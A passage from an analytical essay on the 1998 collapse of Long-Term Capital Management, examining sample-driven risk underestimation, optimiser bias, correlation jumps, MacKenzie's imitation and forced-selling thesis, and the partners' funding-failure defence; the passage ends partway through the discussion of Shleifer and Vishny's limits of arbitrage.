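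Jorion blamed the sample of data used to estimate the fund's risk. In many cases, according to Rahl, LTCM's models went back only three years, and other samples from recent history would have produced a daily standard deviation of $200 million. On that estimate, the loss of 21 August was 2.75 standard deviations, which would be expected about once every 16 months under a normal distribution, and the loss for all of August was a little under two. The fund's 1 percent VaR for a month would have been about $2.1 billion, more than two-fifths of its capital, and its yearly volatility would have been over 60 percent. LTCM would have had to cut its positions by about two-thirds to keep to the 20 percent volatility it had told investors to expect.

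This is strong evidence that the choice of sample mattered, but it also complicates Jorion's argument. If reasonable samples give results that differ by a factor of more than four, someone has to choose one before the crisis, and the prudent choice is easier to see afterwards. MacKenzie's account also differs slightly from Rahl's, since LTCM's partners told him they had estimated correlations from five years of data.

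Markets had been fairly quiet. Jorion, in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, counted large monthly moves by decade. US shares lost more than 5 percent in nine months of the 1980s and five months of the 1990s. The gold price moved by more than 5 percent in 41 months of the 1980s and 18 of the 1990s, and the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar moved that much in 21 months of the 1980s and 12 of the 1990s. He collected these counts to rebut a claim that new methods of risk management had made markets more turbulent. The figures for the 1990s include the 1998 crisis, so the years that LTCM could study were, if anything, even quieter.

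The obvious exception to the calm was 1994, LTCM's first year, when American interest rates rose sharply after a long stable period, many bond investors lost heavily, and Orange County in California went bankrupt. LTCM made 28 percent before fees. This is limited evidence that the fund could survive a crisis, because its trades offset a general rise in interest rates almost completely. The year was much less of a test of its exposure to price gaps between similar assets, on which it lost money in 1998.

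### Why choosing and measuring with the same estimates hides risk

The estimates form a covariance matrix, a table of the variance of every trade (its standard deviation squared) and the covariance of every pair. According to *Value at Risk* (Feridun, 2005), LTCM chose its positions to earn the highest expected return, subject to the single constraint that its perceived risk not exceed that of the US securities market. The choice of positions and the check on the constraint both depend on this matrix, so any error in it affects both.

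A trade that works like selling insurance might earn an average of 1 in ordinary months, with a standard deviation of 1, and lose 30 in one month out of a hundred. Its true average is about 0.7 a month and its true standard deviation about 3.2. Three years of data have a 70 percent chance (0.99³⁶) of containing no bad month, and five years a 55 percent chance. A trader relying on a sample with no bad month would estimate both the average and the standard deviation at about 1, and so overrate the trade's return per unit of risk almost fivefold.

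An optimiser, meaning a procedure that finds the mix with the highest expected profit for a given amount of estimated risk, makes this worse. Let μᵢ be the expected profit on one unit of trade i, sᵢ its estimated standard deviation and wᵢ the amount held, and assume that the trades are uncorrelated. Adding a little more of trade i raises expected profit by μᵢ and estimated variance by 2wᵢsᵢ². At the best mix, profit per unit of extra variance has to be the same for every trade, since otherwise the fund could gain by shifting money from one to another. Therefore

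wᵢ is proportional to μᵢ / sᵢ²

A trade whose standard deviation the sample understates by a factor of three gets nine times the money it should.

Suppose a fund has ten equally good trades, each with an expected profit of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. It estimates the standard deviation correctly for nine of them but puts the tenth's at one-third.

| Portfolio | Estimated profit per unit of risk | True profit per unit of risk | True volatility ÷ estimated volatility |
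|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of all ten | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.05 |
| Optimised on the estimates | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.24 |

With equal amounts in each trade, the error makes the fund 5 percent more volatile than estimated; after optimisation, the fund is more than twice as volatile as estimated. The optimised portfolio looks much better than the equally weighted one but is much worse, because the error both inflates its score and shifts money heavily into the trade whose danger the sample missed. Optimising further increases this hidden exposure.

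The result does not depend on the sample being calm. Write kᵢ for the true variance of a trade divided by its estimated variance. For uncorrelated trades of equal true merit, the optimised portfolio has

true variance / estimated variance = k̄ + variance(k) / k̄

where k̄ is the average of the kᵢ. Even if the errors cancel out, so that k̄ = 1, the ratio is above 1 whenever they differ from trade to trade. Jorion could therefore say that the method "inevitably" biases the measurement of risk. A calm sample raises k̄ as well, and it raises k most for the trades that resemble insurance.

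Convergence trades add a further difficulty, because their low risk comes from a correlation close to 1. If a fund buys one asset and shorts another, each with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ between them, the pair has a standard deviation of

σ × √[2(1 − ρ)]

If two assets each have volatility σ, holding one and shorting an equal amount of the other has a volatility of 0.14σ when their correlation is 0.99. At a correlation of 0.96 it is 0.28σ, so an error of three hundredths doubles the risk. At 0.80 the risk is four and a half times the original estimate. LTCM needed high correlations between the two sides of each trade and low correlations between different trades. In 1998 the hedges within its trades became less effective just as the trades began to move together.

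LTCM may not have chosen its positions this mechanically. MacKenzie's interviews suggest that the partners treated models only as a guide, while Feridun and Rahl, who describe the fund as an optimiser, were working from published accounts. But a weaker form of the argument holds even without formal optimisation, because a trader who takes larger positions in spreads that have moved little in the past makes the same selection by hand. Meriwether insisted on a reason for each gap, which protected the fund against spurious patterns but did little to show how far a gap might widen before it closed. Nobody can tell from the public record how large the bias was in LTCM's case.

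### Index options

The options that cost LTCM $1.3 billion in 1998 show the problem most clearly. By 1997 banks and other firms were selling savers products that paid out if the stock market rose and limited their losses if it fell. To cover themselves, the sellers wanted options lasting several years, which were scarce. According to *Arbitrage*, five-year options on the S&P 500 index of American shares traded at implied volatilities of 20 percent and more, although the index's actual volatility had been only 10 to 13 percent for several years. LTCM sold large quantities of these options.

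A seller can offset most of the risk that the index rises or falls by trading index futures and adjusting the hedge as the index moves. What remains is a bet on volatility. Over a short time Δt, the hedged seller makes approximately

½ × Γ × S² × (implied volatility² − actual volatility²) × Δt

where S is the level of the index and Γ (gamma) measures how fast the required hedge changes as the index moves. The seller gains in quiet periods and loses when the index swings by more than the option price implied.

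The standard model values such an option at about 18 percent of the index when volatility is 20 percent, but at only 9 to 12 percent when volatility is 10 to 13 percent. If the next five years resembled the recent past, a seller who hedged without cost could expect to keep the difference, 6 to 9 percent of the index. That profit depends entirely on the volatility estimate. Rahl finds a daily standard deviation of 1.16 percent for the Dow Jones index of American shares from 1896 to 2011, or about 18 percent a year. On that longer record, which includes several crashes, a price based on 20 percent hardly looks like an error.

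LTCM had other reasons for the trade. It could name the buyers who were pushing up the price, which is good evidence that they were paying some premium. Shorter options also traded at implied volatilities well below 20 percent, but this is weaker support, because a five-year option also covers the four years after a one-year option expires. The fund was right to think that it was being paid to take a risk that others wanted to shed, but it probably overestimated how well it was being paid for that risk.

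LTCM did not have five years to find out whether the trade would make money. The average implied volatility of these options rose from 23 percent in June and July 1998 to just over 30 percent in September, and the fund had to hand over collateral as their price rose.

### European convergence

*Case Study* lists convergence among European government bonds as one of the fund's four main types of trade. Investors had long demanded a high yield to hold Italian bonds because they doubted the state's finances. As monetary union approached, LTCM and others bet that this extra yield would shrink, since a country that joined would share a currency and a central bank with Germany. A trader who owned Italian bonds and was short German ones would gain as the two yields converged.

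This trade also depended on its period, but LTCM could not have fitted it to past data, because no past sample contained a European monetary union. The trade relied on a political judgement that proved correct. MacKenzie suggests that the bet may have contributed to its own success, because money flowing into Italian bonds cut the government's interest bill, which helped Italy to qualify.

But yields can converge in this way only once. These one-time gains, recorded alongside gains from trades that might be repeated for decades, raised the average return that investors and lenders treated as a sign of LTCM's skill. Lowenstein's breakdown of the 1998 losses has no separate entry for European convergence. The trade is therefore stronger evidence that the fund's record from 1994 to 1997 overstated its skill than that the trade caused the collapse. Rosenfeld told MacKenzie "Yes, big" when asked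 whether opportunities had been drying up over those years.

### Safety margins and stress tests

LTCM's partners knew that a quiet sample could mislead them. They assumed a figure of 15 basis points a year for the dollar swap spread, when the observed figure was about 12. Meriwether told MacKenzie that the fund ran analyses with correlations of about 0.3, at least three times what it had observed. *TA Solution* adds that, over short horizons, LTCM assumed its trades were positively correlated to allow for a shortage of buyers. Until the crisis the margins looked ample, since actual volatility was 11 percent a year, below the model's 14.5.

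According to *Arbitrage*, the stress tests went beyond the statistics and also covered a default by Italy and a devaluation by China. LTCM calculated how much cash it would need if lenders suddenly raised their haircuts, and set that money aside. It effectively bought insurance against an Italian default, and it arranged its positions to limit the damage from a failure of monetary union.

MacKenzie convincingly uses these precautions to reject the popular story that the partners had blind faith in their models. Jorion's criticism can still hold, because a person may distrust an estimate and yet correct it by too little. The fund raised its estimate of swap-spread volatility by a quarter, to a standard deviation of 15 basis points a year. That is equivalent to about 7 basis points over two and a half months, the time between the midpoints of June–July and September 1998. The average dollar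 swap spread rose from 41 to 64 basis points between those two periods, more than three times the fund's corrected figure.

According to Feridun, LTCM told investors to expect a loss of 20 percent or more in one year out of fifty. That fits a fund with an annual volatility of 20 percent and an expected return of about 21 percent. The monthly odds he reports, a loss of at least 10 percent in one month out of ten, look garbled, since such a fund would lose that much in about one month out of fifty. Even at an annual volatility of 20 percent, the loss of August 1998 was more than seven standard deviations.

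### How much the jump in correlation explains

During the crisis, LTCM's partner Richard Leahy told MacKenzie, correlations between the fund's positions rose to around 0.7. Many accounts treat this as the heart of the failure, and a simple calculation shows how much of the loss it can explain. For thirteen equal positions with the same correlation r between every pair, portfolio volatility is proportional to

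√[13 × (1 + 12r)]

| Correlation between positions | Portfolio volatility, as a multiple of one position's |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 7.7 |
| 0.7 | 11.1 |

A rise from 0.1 to 0.7 roughly doubles the portfolio's volatility. A rise from 0.3, the level LTCM allowed for, multiplies it by 1.4.

The modelled volatility of 14.5 percent a year is 4.2 percent a month, so a loss of 44 percent is about ten standard deviations. Rahl's count is lower, at 8.3, because he works in dollars, and the monthly standard deviation of $206 million was a larger share of the fund's capital by August, when earlier losses had reduced that capital. If the model already assumed 0.3, the rise to 0.7 raises monthly volatility to 6 percent, and the loss is still about seven standard deviations.

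The 14.5 percent may not have included the whole safety margin. For thirteen equal positions, raising correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 and every standard deviation by a quarter would turn an observed volatility of 11 percent into about 20 percent, also the figure LTCM gave investors. The analyses at 0.3 may therefore have been a side calculation. If so, August's loss should be measured against the volatility at a correlation of 0.1, which makes it about five standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a monthly loss that large would occur about once in half a million years.

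So correlation alone does not explain the loss. For August to count as a one-in-a-hundred month, the volatility of the individual positions would also have had to rise two- or threefold. The movement of the dollar swap spread suggests that it did. A stress test in which all thirteen positions lost three standard deviations in the same month would have shown a loss of 21 to 31 percent of capital, depending on the correlation assumed. The fund lost more than that in August, though the test would have been severe by the standards of the time.

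Some of the discrepancy comes from the normal curve. Rahl counts the days on which the Dow moved by more than five standard deviations between 1896 and 2011. The curve predicts 0.02 such days, but there were 87, including nine with moves beyond ten standard deviations. A model with a more realistic curve would have made LTCM's losses look less improbable. Yet nine moves beyond ten standard deviations in 116 years is still very few, and LTCM had two losses of twelve standard deviations exactly a month apart. Two such losses so close together suggest that volatility had changed, rather than that the fund was unlucky twice.

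Accounts differ on what pushed the correlations up. Jorion's criticism that the fund was too concentrated implies that its trades had always shared a risk that didn't show in quiet years. Shirreff, in *Lessons from the Collapse of Hedge Fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, likewise describes most of the bets as variations on a single convergence theme. Feridun lists the shared exposures as liquidity, credit and volatility. MacKenzie instead blames imitators who held the same positions. In either case, five years of low correlations were a poor guide. The partners came to accept at least part of the criticism. Kolman (2007) reports in *LTCM Speaks* that they admitted in private presentations after the collapse that they had badly misjudged market dynamics and volatility.

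### Estimating risk separately for turbulent months

Critics who accept that LTCM's estimates were too low disagree about the remedy. Feridun regards VaR as the best available measure of risk, provided that a fund adds proper stress tests. Rahl would abandon VaR because no sample is the right one, and cites the Dow's kurtosis as evidence. Kurtosis measures how much rare, large moves contribute to the total variation, and a normal curve has a kurtosis of 3. The Dow's was 4.6 in the 1970s and rose to 70.9 in the 1980s, mainly because of a single day in October 1987.

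In *Optimal Portfolios in Good and Bad Times* (1999), Chow, Jacquier and colleagues proposed a middle course within months of LTCM's collapse, and they cite the collapse as a reason for their work. An ordinary covariance matrix gives every month equal weight, so a few turbulent months have little effect on the estimate when most months are quiet. They estimated one matrix for quiet months and another for turbulent months, then combined the two.

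To sort the months, they measured how unusual each one was:

d = (y − μ) Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)′

Here y is the list of that month's returns, μ the list of average returns and Σ the covariance matrix for the whole sample. For uncorrelated assets, d is the sum of each return's squared distance from its average, measured in standard deviations. Correlated assets can also produce a high d by moving apart when they normally move together. August 1998 qualified as turbulent because American shares fell 15 percent and emerging-market shares 25 percent. September qualified because American shares rose while other developed markets fell, and commodities, which usually move against shares, rose too.

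Chow and colleagues applied this to data from January 1988 to September 1998 for eight types of asset that Harvard University used as benchmarks for its endowment. Of the 129 months, 27 counted as turbulent. In those months the average standard deviation was 18.3 percent a year, compared with 11.7 percent for the whole sample. The average correlation, leaving out commodities, was 0.23, compared with 0.17 for the whole sample.

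They then combined the two matrices:

Σ* = a × p × Σ(quiet) + b × (1 − p) × Σ(turbulent)

The investor chooses p, the probability of a quiet month, and the weights a and b, which add up to 2 and express how much the investor dislikes risk in quiet and turbulent months respectively. This separates a forecast of how often markets will be turbulent from a preference about how much a loss would hurt when they are. A fund that invests borrowed money has good reason to set b high, since it may fail before its returns average out.

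| Matrix used to choose the portfolio | Expected return | Volatility, all months | Volatility, turbulent months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 8.8% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Combined (p = ½, b = 1.5 × a) | 8.1% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| Turbulent months only | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.2% |

An investor using the combined matrix would give up about three-quarters of a percentage point of expected return a year but face 30 percent less volatility in turbulent months. The method also weakens the link that Jorion criticised, because the estimates used to choose positions no longer come mostly from quiet months.

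Estimating risk from turbulent months would have helped LTCM less than these figures suggest. Chow and colleagues point out that correlations measured in a group of extreme months are higher even if the market has not changed, so part of the increase they found comes from selecting those months. They also had only 27 turbulent months from which to estimate 36 variances and covariances. Their whole-sample portfolio was 70 percent more volatile in turbulent months. If LTCM had raised its own volatility estimate by the same proportion, to about 25 percent a year, its loss in August 1998 would still have been six standard deviations.

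Their sample also covered more than ten years and included the crisis itself. The same procedure, applied to three quiet years, would still have labelled the least quiet months as turbulent, and the estimate drawn from those months would have been far too low.

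## The view that imitation changed the market

According to the statistical explanation, LTCM measured the market of 1998 badly. MacKenzie argues in *Arbitrage* that LTCM's strategy also changed the market. In his account, LTCM's success led other firms to copy its trades, until much of its portfolio overlapped with theirs. He calls the combined positions a superportfolio. When some holders sold in 1998, they moved prices against the rest, who then sold too. Russia's default set off the crisis, but on this view volatility and correlations jumped partly because the strategy had spread.

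MacKenzie accepts that there was a flight to quality, but he thinks forced sales also moved prices, sometimes in the opposite direction. Something seems to have amplified the original shock. In *Systemic Aspects of Recent Turbulence in Mature Markets*, an article in an International Monetary Fund magazine, Schinasi (1999) observed that the turbulence looked out of proportion to the events that triggered it.

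### How the trades spread

Traders were already copying Meriwether's group when it was at Salomon. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs from 1985 to 1987, told MacKenzie how they did it. The value of a mortgage bond depends on how many homeowners will repay early, and each firm had its own model for predicting that. If Salomon bought a bond that offered only five basis points of extra yield according to a rival trader's model, he concluded that Salomon's model showed far more, perhaps 100, and adjusted his own until it gave a similar answer.

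LTCM tried to hide its positions by using different banks for the two halves of a trade. But a bank that knew one half could often guess the other, because few assets were close enough substitutes for the first. Some trades, such as the one in Royal Dutch and Shell shares, required no guessing because academics had written about the prices of those shares before LTCM existed.

Meriwether recalled that other traders were being told, "LTCM made $2 billion last year. Can't you?" In January 1998 a new fund, Convergence Asset Management, raised $700 million in a month from investors whom LTCM had turned away. Costas Kaplanis, who became Salomon's head of global arbitrage that year, said that bets on British and American swap spreads had become "consensus trades". No other firm held LTCM's whole portfolio, but together the others held much of it. At first this probably helped LTCM, since more buyers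 of the cheap asset made prices converge sooner.

Traders can also end up in the same position without copying one another. Beunza and Stark (2009), in *Reflexivity and Systemic Risk in Quantitative Finance*, describe more than sixty visits to a Wall Street bank between 1999 and 2003. They watched traders who bet on whether announced mergers would go through. These traders estimated the odds from their own research, then worked out their rivals' estimate from the market price. Suppose that the target company's shares will be worth D if the merger succeeds and F if it fails, and that they now trade at P. Ignoring interest and any reward for risk,

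implied probability = (P − F) / (D − F)

If D is $50, F is $40 and the shares trade at $48, the implied probability is 80 percent. A trader who estimates 95 percent will wonder what he has missed. Beunza and Stark call this reflexive modelling, and they distinguish it from herding because a disagreement makes traders search harder instead of giving up their own view. In one case the traders searched news databases, then telephoned a broker, who told them hardly any rivals were in the deal. They decided that the price was uninformative and bought more.

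This check fails when everybody has overlooked the same risk. In June 2001 the European Commission opposed General Electric's takeover of Honeywell, which American regulators had approved. The Commission had never before blocked a merger that American regulators had cleared, and the traders' databases contained no such case. The press had reported the Commission's doubts since February, but the price gap barely moved, and the others' calm reassured each trader. The desk's manager had encouraged a bigger bet, so the desk lost $6 million instead of a possible $4 million. Merger traders as a group lost $2.8 billion.

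Beunza and Stark also reproduce a rare measurement of overlap in one of LTCM's own trades. Merger traders held 34 percent of the shares of Ciena, the target in the telecommunications takeover that hurt LTCM on the morning of 21 August 1998. They lost almost $1.2 billion, in 2004 dollars, when the deal failed. Merger trades differ from swap trades in that traders' bets have little effect on whether two companies merge, whereas a swap spread is a price that holders can move by selling.

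### From Salomon's sales to a general retreat

The conglomerate Travelers took over Salomon in 1997. Salomon's American arbitrage desk had done less well since Meriwether's group left, and by June 1998 it was down about $200 million for the year. Travelers' chairman, Sanford Weill, decided to close it, and the firm announced the closure on 7 July. Kaplanis advised against selling the desk's positions quickly, but the firm went ahead and gave the job to its customer desk. That desk did not have to answer for the losses, and Kaplanis said it sold faster as a result. As Salomon sold, prices moved against it and everyone else in the same trades.

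LTCM's results suggest that these sales did the fund limited damage at first. It lost about $760 million in May and June, slightly more than the total fall in its capital from January to the end of July. It cannot have lost much in July unless it had made good profits in the spring. The sales may still have used up buyers who were needed in August, and MacKenzie himself calls the sales a background factor.

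Russia's default then hurt many holders of similar positions at once. Credit Suisse lost about $1.3 billion, and a hedge fund called High-Risk Opportunities went bankrupt. Some investors had hedged their rouble bonds by shorting Russia's foreign-currency bonds, but Russia did not default on those, so the hedge paid less than they had expected. Firms with Russian losses sold other positions to meet demands for cash. The Bank for International Settlements' *Turmoil in asset markets* similarly reports that highly leveraged investors closed positions after margin calls, which are demands for more collateral.

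Other traders sold because their managers or investors lost patience. A large British bank with no tradition of arbitrage was the first to start abandoning the bet on sterling swap spreads, and its sales hurt both Salomon and LTCM. Kaplanis said a trader who was $10 million down could expect an order to get out, even without a formal rule. Most hedge funds let investors leave sooner than LTCM did, and their managers feared withdrawals after a loss of about 15 percent, so many sold positions they still expected to pay off.

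Rosenfeld said LTCM's partners had assumed the opposite, that wider spreads would attract other arbitrageurs, whose purchases would limit the widening. In *The Sociology of Arbitrage*, a critical comment on MacKenzie's work, Iain Hardie, a bond banker turned researcher, proposes a stricter definition of arbitrage. Under it, much of what people call arbitrage resembles ordinary investing, because the result depends on what other people do. The label can mislead a trader into seeing a wider spread as a better bargain without asking whether the later buyers he depends on will come.

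The two men kept the looser meaning in a later joint paper. *A Price is a Social Thing* (Beunza, Hardie and MacKenzie, 2006) defines arbitrage as trading that seeks low-risk profits from price discrepancies in the same or similar assets. They concede that in practice it always seems to need some capital and carry some risk, but point out that a purist definition would exclude even the real trades that keep option prices in line with theory. Hardie's criticism barely weakens the superportfolio explanation, which relies on his point that each holder's results depend on what the others do.

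### The jump in correlations

A simple model shows how forced selling could raise volatility and correlation together. Suppose that the return on each trade is the sum of two independent parts: its own news, with variance N, and a push from common selling, with variance C, that affects every trade equally. The correlation between any two trades is then

ρ = C / (C + N)

At LTCM's observed correlation of 0.1, the variance the trades share (C) is one-ninth of the variance from each trade's own news (N). At the 0.7 that Leahy reported for the crisis, C is seven-thirds of N, which is 21 times as large relative to N. Even if N stayed the same, each trade's total variance would triple and its volatility would rise by about 70 percent. For thirteen equal trades, the higher volatility and correlation together multiply the portfolio's volatility by 3.6. If the fund's modelled volatility assumed a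 correlation of 0.1, the August loss was about three standard deviations at the higher volatility, rather than about ten. Even three overstates how surprising the loss was, because forced sales always push prices against the remaining holders, who should therefore expect a loss.

A panic would also raise correlations, because a sudden preference for safe assets moves many prices at once. The jump in correlations is therefore not enough to show that imitators were responsible.

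Part of the jump may also be the statistical effect that Chow and colleagues noted, which raises measured correlations in turbulent periods even if the market has not changed. Loretan and English (2000), in *Evaluating "Correlation Breakdowns" During Periods of Market Volatility*, a Federal Reserve paper, show how large it should be. Suppose that one asset's return is a multiple of the other's plus independent noise, and that the variance of the other asset is k times its normal level. Then

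measured correlation = ρ / √[ρ² + (1 − ρ²) / k]

If volatility triples, k is 9 and a true correlation of 0.1 appears as 0.29. Volatility would have to reach almost ten times its normal level for the same correlation to appear as 0.7. The effect is even weaker if the noise also grows, so it cannot explain most of the rise that Leahy described.

Higher volatility may explain most of the rise in correlations across the wider market. Loretan and English quote a central-bank study of 26 yield spreads in ten economies. The average correlation was 0.11 in the first half of 1998, 0.37 from mid-August to mid-September, and 0.12 after mid-October. Tripling volatility would raise a correlation of 0.11 to 0.32. According to BIS's *CGFS publishes review of financial market events in autumn 1998* (1999), the working group behind the study assembled a large set of prices and interviewed market participants.

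LTCM's trades seem to have moved together much more closely than yield spreads in general, as one would expect if many firms were selling the same positions. But a partner gave the figure of 0.7 in an interview, without a published calculation to support it. Most of LTCM's trades also favoured the less liquid asset, so a panic alone would have made them move together more than usual.

### Separating imitation from panic

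MacKenzie therefore looked for cases in which a flight to quality and a superportfolio would have different effects. In some markets LTCM held only part of a group of similar assets. A panic should move the whole group by similar amounts, whereas forced sales should most affect the assets that LTCM and its imitators held. In a few trades LTCM reversed its usual practice, owning the safer or more liquid asset and shorting the other. A panic should widen the gap between the two, while forced sales should narrow it or at least slow its widening. Nobody knows exactly what the imitators held, so he used LTCM's positions as a stand-in.

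| Market | Average, June–July 1998 | Average, September 1998 | Rise | LTCM's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Implied volatility, five-year index options** | | | | |
| Britain | 22.9% | 32.4% | 9.5 points | Had sold options |
| Switzerland | 26.1% | 35.5% | 9.4 points | Had sold options |
| Germany | 26.5% | 35.5% | 9.0 points | Had sold options |
| United States | 23.0% | 30.3% | 7.3 points | Had sold options |
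| France | 25.8% | 32.9% | 7.1 points | Had sold options |
| Japan | 25.6% | 30.3% | 4.7 points | Had not sold options |
| **Swap spreads, basis points** | | | | |
| Britain | 52 | 92 | 40 | Bet on a fall |
| United States | 41 | 64 | 23 | Bet on a fall |
| Japan | 34 | 41 | 7 | Neutral |
| France | 17 | 23 | 6 | Bet on a rise |

Both sets of figures fit the superportfolio explanation. Volatility rose least in the one country where LTCM had not sold options, and swap spreads rose most where it had bet they would fall. MacKenzie adds, without giving figures, that the swap spread also widened sharply in Sweden, where arbitrageurs had bet it would fall, and only modestly in Germany, where LTCM had bet it would rise.

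He then went through all thirteen of LTCM's major positions. He had price data for nine, and all nine moved in a way consistent with forced sales. Five were inconsistent with a flight to quality, and another four may have been.

Two of LTCM's smaller trades are especially useful for judging whether forced selling moved prices. The fund owned commercial mortgage bonds with the top credit rating, AAA. Their yields rose by 23 basis points relative to Libor, while those of AA corporate bonds, which were more likely to default, rose by only 3. Investors may have avoided the mortgage bonds simply because they were hard to sell. LTCM also owned options on German interest-rate swaps. Their implied volatility should have risen in a panic, but it fell, as it would if the owners were selling. This fall is harder to explain without forced sales, particularly as BIS reports that the implied volatility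 of bond yields rose during the crisis.

The swap figures compare bonds of very different maturities, and matching the maturities helps MacKenzie's case. The British bond had about 23 years to run and the French one 27, and their spreads rose by 40 and 6 basis points respectively. The American and Japanese bonds both had about nine years left, and their spreads rose by 23 and 7 basis points.

A bigger weakness is that the panic probably varied in severity between countries. The BIS reports that Japan was already in recession, and that gaps between government bond yields widened less among the countries about to adopt the euro. The liquidity of swaps and government bonds also differed by country. These differences may explain some of the small rises in Japan and France. They explain the German case less well, because investors treated German government bonds as a refuge, which should have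 widened the German swap spread considerably.

The comparisons are also few. If LTCM's positions had been irrelevant, Japan would still have had a one-in-six chance of showing the smallest rise in volatility of the six countries. The gap between Japan and France, 2.4 points, is no larger than the range among the five countries where LTCM had sold options. The swap evidence is a little stronger, because of the six countries, including Sweden and Germany, the three where arbitrageurs had bet on a fall had the three largest rises. Chance would produce that result one time in twenty. Japan appears in both comparisons, so multiplying the two probabilities would exaggerate the evidence.

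The price data came from JWM Partners, the firm that Meriwether founded after LTCM. Its partners had an obvious reason to blame imitators rather than their own estimates. Swap spreads are easy to check against other records, but the prices of five-year index options depended on quotations from a few dealers. Beunza and colleagues report that MacKenzie also interviewed 26 arbitrageurs, whom he found by "snowball" sampling, in which each contact leads to others. That method may well favour people who made similar trades.

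The most serious difficulty is that LTCM's own distress could have produced the same pattern without any imitators. Meriwether's letter of 2 September leaked almost at once, and other traders then avoided assets they thought the fund would have to sell. Banks that had bought options from LTCM could also claim more collateral by quoting higher volatilities. MacKenzie accepts that a run on the fund and an unravelling superportfolio would affect prices in the same way. His averages for options and swap spreads compare June–July with September and leave out August. Prices from the last two weeks of August would have made a better test, because LTCM's losses were not yet public.

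The test is fairly good evidence that prices moved most where LTCM had positions. The evidence that imitators caused those moves comes mainly from the interviews, especially the one with Kaplanis, who described his own firm's sales. MacKenzie also cites the calm of autumn 2001, when far less money was in such trades.

### Value-at-risk limits and forced sales

Banks' own risk controls may have added to the selling, as MacKenzie argued in a 2000 essay in the London Review of Books. Many banks limited each trading desk's VaR, which rises with both the size of a position and the volatility of its price. A desk at its limit therefore has to sell when its estimate of volatility goes up. One trader, who thought accountants ran many banks, summed up their attitude: "Well, you've hit your risk limit. Close the position."

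Suppose that estimated volatility rises by 5 percent, so that every desk at its limit sells about 5 percent of its position. If each 1 percent that they sell raises volatility by a further c percent, the rounds of selling add up to roughly

total sales = 5% / (1 − c)

The desks sell about 10 percent in total if c is 0.5 and 25 percent if c is 0.8. As c approaches 1, the selling no longer dies out. The value of c depends on how much of the market these desks hold and how similar their positions are. A limit that protects a single bank can therefore make a crisis worse if many banks have limits and hold the same trades.

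Jorion replied in 2002 that there was no evidence that this had happened. He pointed out that banks with different positions could trade with one another without moving prices much. In a study of six large American commercial banks from January 1998 to March 2000, the banks' daily trading revenues had an average correlation of only 0.12.

He also examined the rule that ties a commercial bank's required capital to its VaR. The requirement is normally three times the average VaR of the previous 60 trading days, and banks must estimate VaR from at least a year of data. If a bank's VaR doubled overnight, the average would be only a third higher after 20 trading days. For a fixed holding of American shares, the requirement peaked at the end of November 1998, when the crisis was over. Banks also held far more capital than required, and the rule did not apply to investment banks or hedge funds.

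This is a convincing answer to the claim that capital rules caused the selling, but it is less convincing about the limits that banks set for their own desks. Jorion notes that regulators made commercial banks use the same slow estimates in their own management decisions, but Salomon and other investment banks were free to use faster ones. A bank's total trading revenue is also weak evidence about its arbitrage desk, and most of the 27 months in the study were calmer than August 1998.

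Jorion concedes that trading losses could have led banks to cut positions, but he argues that this has nothing to do with VaR, since simpler rules would have had the same effect. His argument is consistent with the superportfolio explanation, which requires only that many holders sold at once, for whatever reason. The London Review of Books essay itself calls the evidence on VaR limits and similar positions "still largely anecdotal", and neither side had records of what individual desks held and when they sold.

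### The calm before 1998

Imitation may also have distorted the data from which LTCM estimated its risks. As more money went into convergence trades, it probably closed price gaps sooner and made spreads narrower and steadier than they would otherwise have been. If so, LTCM's five years of data came from a period when arbitrageurs were entering the market, and were a poor guide to how spreads would behave when they left.

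Events after the crisis fit this idea. Correlations among yield spreads were back to normal after mid-October 1998, but the London Review of Books essay reports that spreads were still unusually wide in late 1999. By then the leading American investment banks had almost completely given up convergence trading, and MacKenzie thinks their absence helped to keep spreads wide. If so, the "equilibrium" level of a spread depended partly on how much money traders had bet on it. However, imitation cannot explain all of the earlier calm, because shares, gold and the mark–dollar exchange rate were calmer too, and convergence traders probably had little influence on those prices.

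## The view that the trades were sound and the funding failed

Forced sales by imitators can move a price a long way, but a trader who never has to sell can wait for it to recover. LTCM's partners argued that most of their trades would have paid off if the fund could have held them. In their view, the wider price gaps of August 1998 made the trades better, and the fund failed because other firms could force it out before the gaps closed.

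### The partners' case

The group had profited from patience before. In 1994, according to Siconolfi and colleagues, LTCM bought $2 billion of 29½-year Treasury bonds and shorted the same amount of 30-year bonds. Six months later it took a profit of $25 million on $12 million of capital. Rosenfeld described an earlier, harsher test to Reeder in the podcast episode *Inside Long Term Capital*. After the stock-market crash of October 1987, Meriwether's group at Salomon lost its whole profit for the year in the first hour of bond trading. Salomon let the group carry on, and Rosenfeld thought the trades it made later that week were its best ever.

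In *Impact on Net Asset Value of August Market Conditions*, a letter to investors that leaked in September, Meriwether (1998) applied the same reasoning to LTCM. Many of the fund's trades had converged by the end of 1997, which was why it had returned $2.7 billion to investors. The price gaps then reopened, the fund added to its positions, and in August the gaps widened much further. About 82 percent of that month's losses came from bets on relative prices, which the partners expected to recover. Meriwether called the new opportunities "among the best that LTCM has ever seen", though he warned that convergence might take six months to two years, or longer.

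He also assured investors that the fund could wait. They could not withdraw any capital before the end of the year, and could take out less than 12 percent of it then. Much of the fund's borrowing was for fixed terms. Kolman adds that most rivals borrowed bonds overnight to short them and might have to return them the next day, while LTCM had arranged to keep the bonds it borrowed for long periods. On paper, LTCM was far from bankruptcy. According to *Arbitrage*, it still had about $4 billion of working capital after August, including a $900 million credit line that it had barely touched, and its positions were using only $2.1 billion.

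*Why Wall Street Flubs* (2009), a critic's blog post about a lecture Rosenfeld gave at MIT, reports that he still thought the strategy was sound and dismissed as a myth the idea that greed and hubris had ruined the fund. He told Reeder that the average investor had earned 19 percent a year, even counting 1998, and that only ten investors had lost money. These figures would be much worse if LTCM had not returned money to investors just before the losses began.

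### Why money leaves when gaps are widest

Seventeen months before the crisis, Shleifer and Vishny's *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) explained how a correct bet can fail for lack of funds. Arbitrageurs know what an asset is worth, but most of their money belongs to investors who can judge them only by results. An investor who sees a loss cannot tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent, so withdrawing money may be reasonable even if the trade has just become more attractive.

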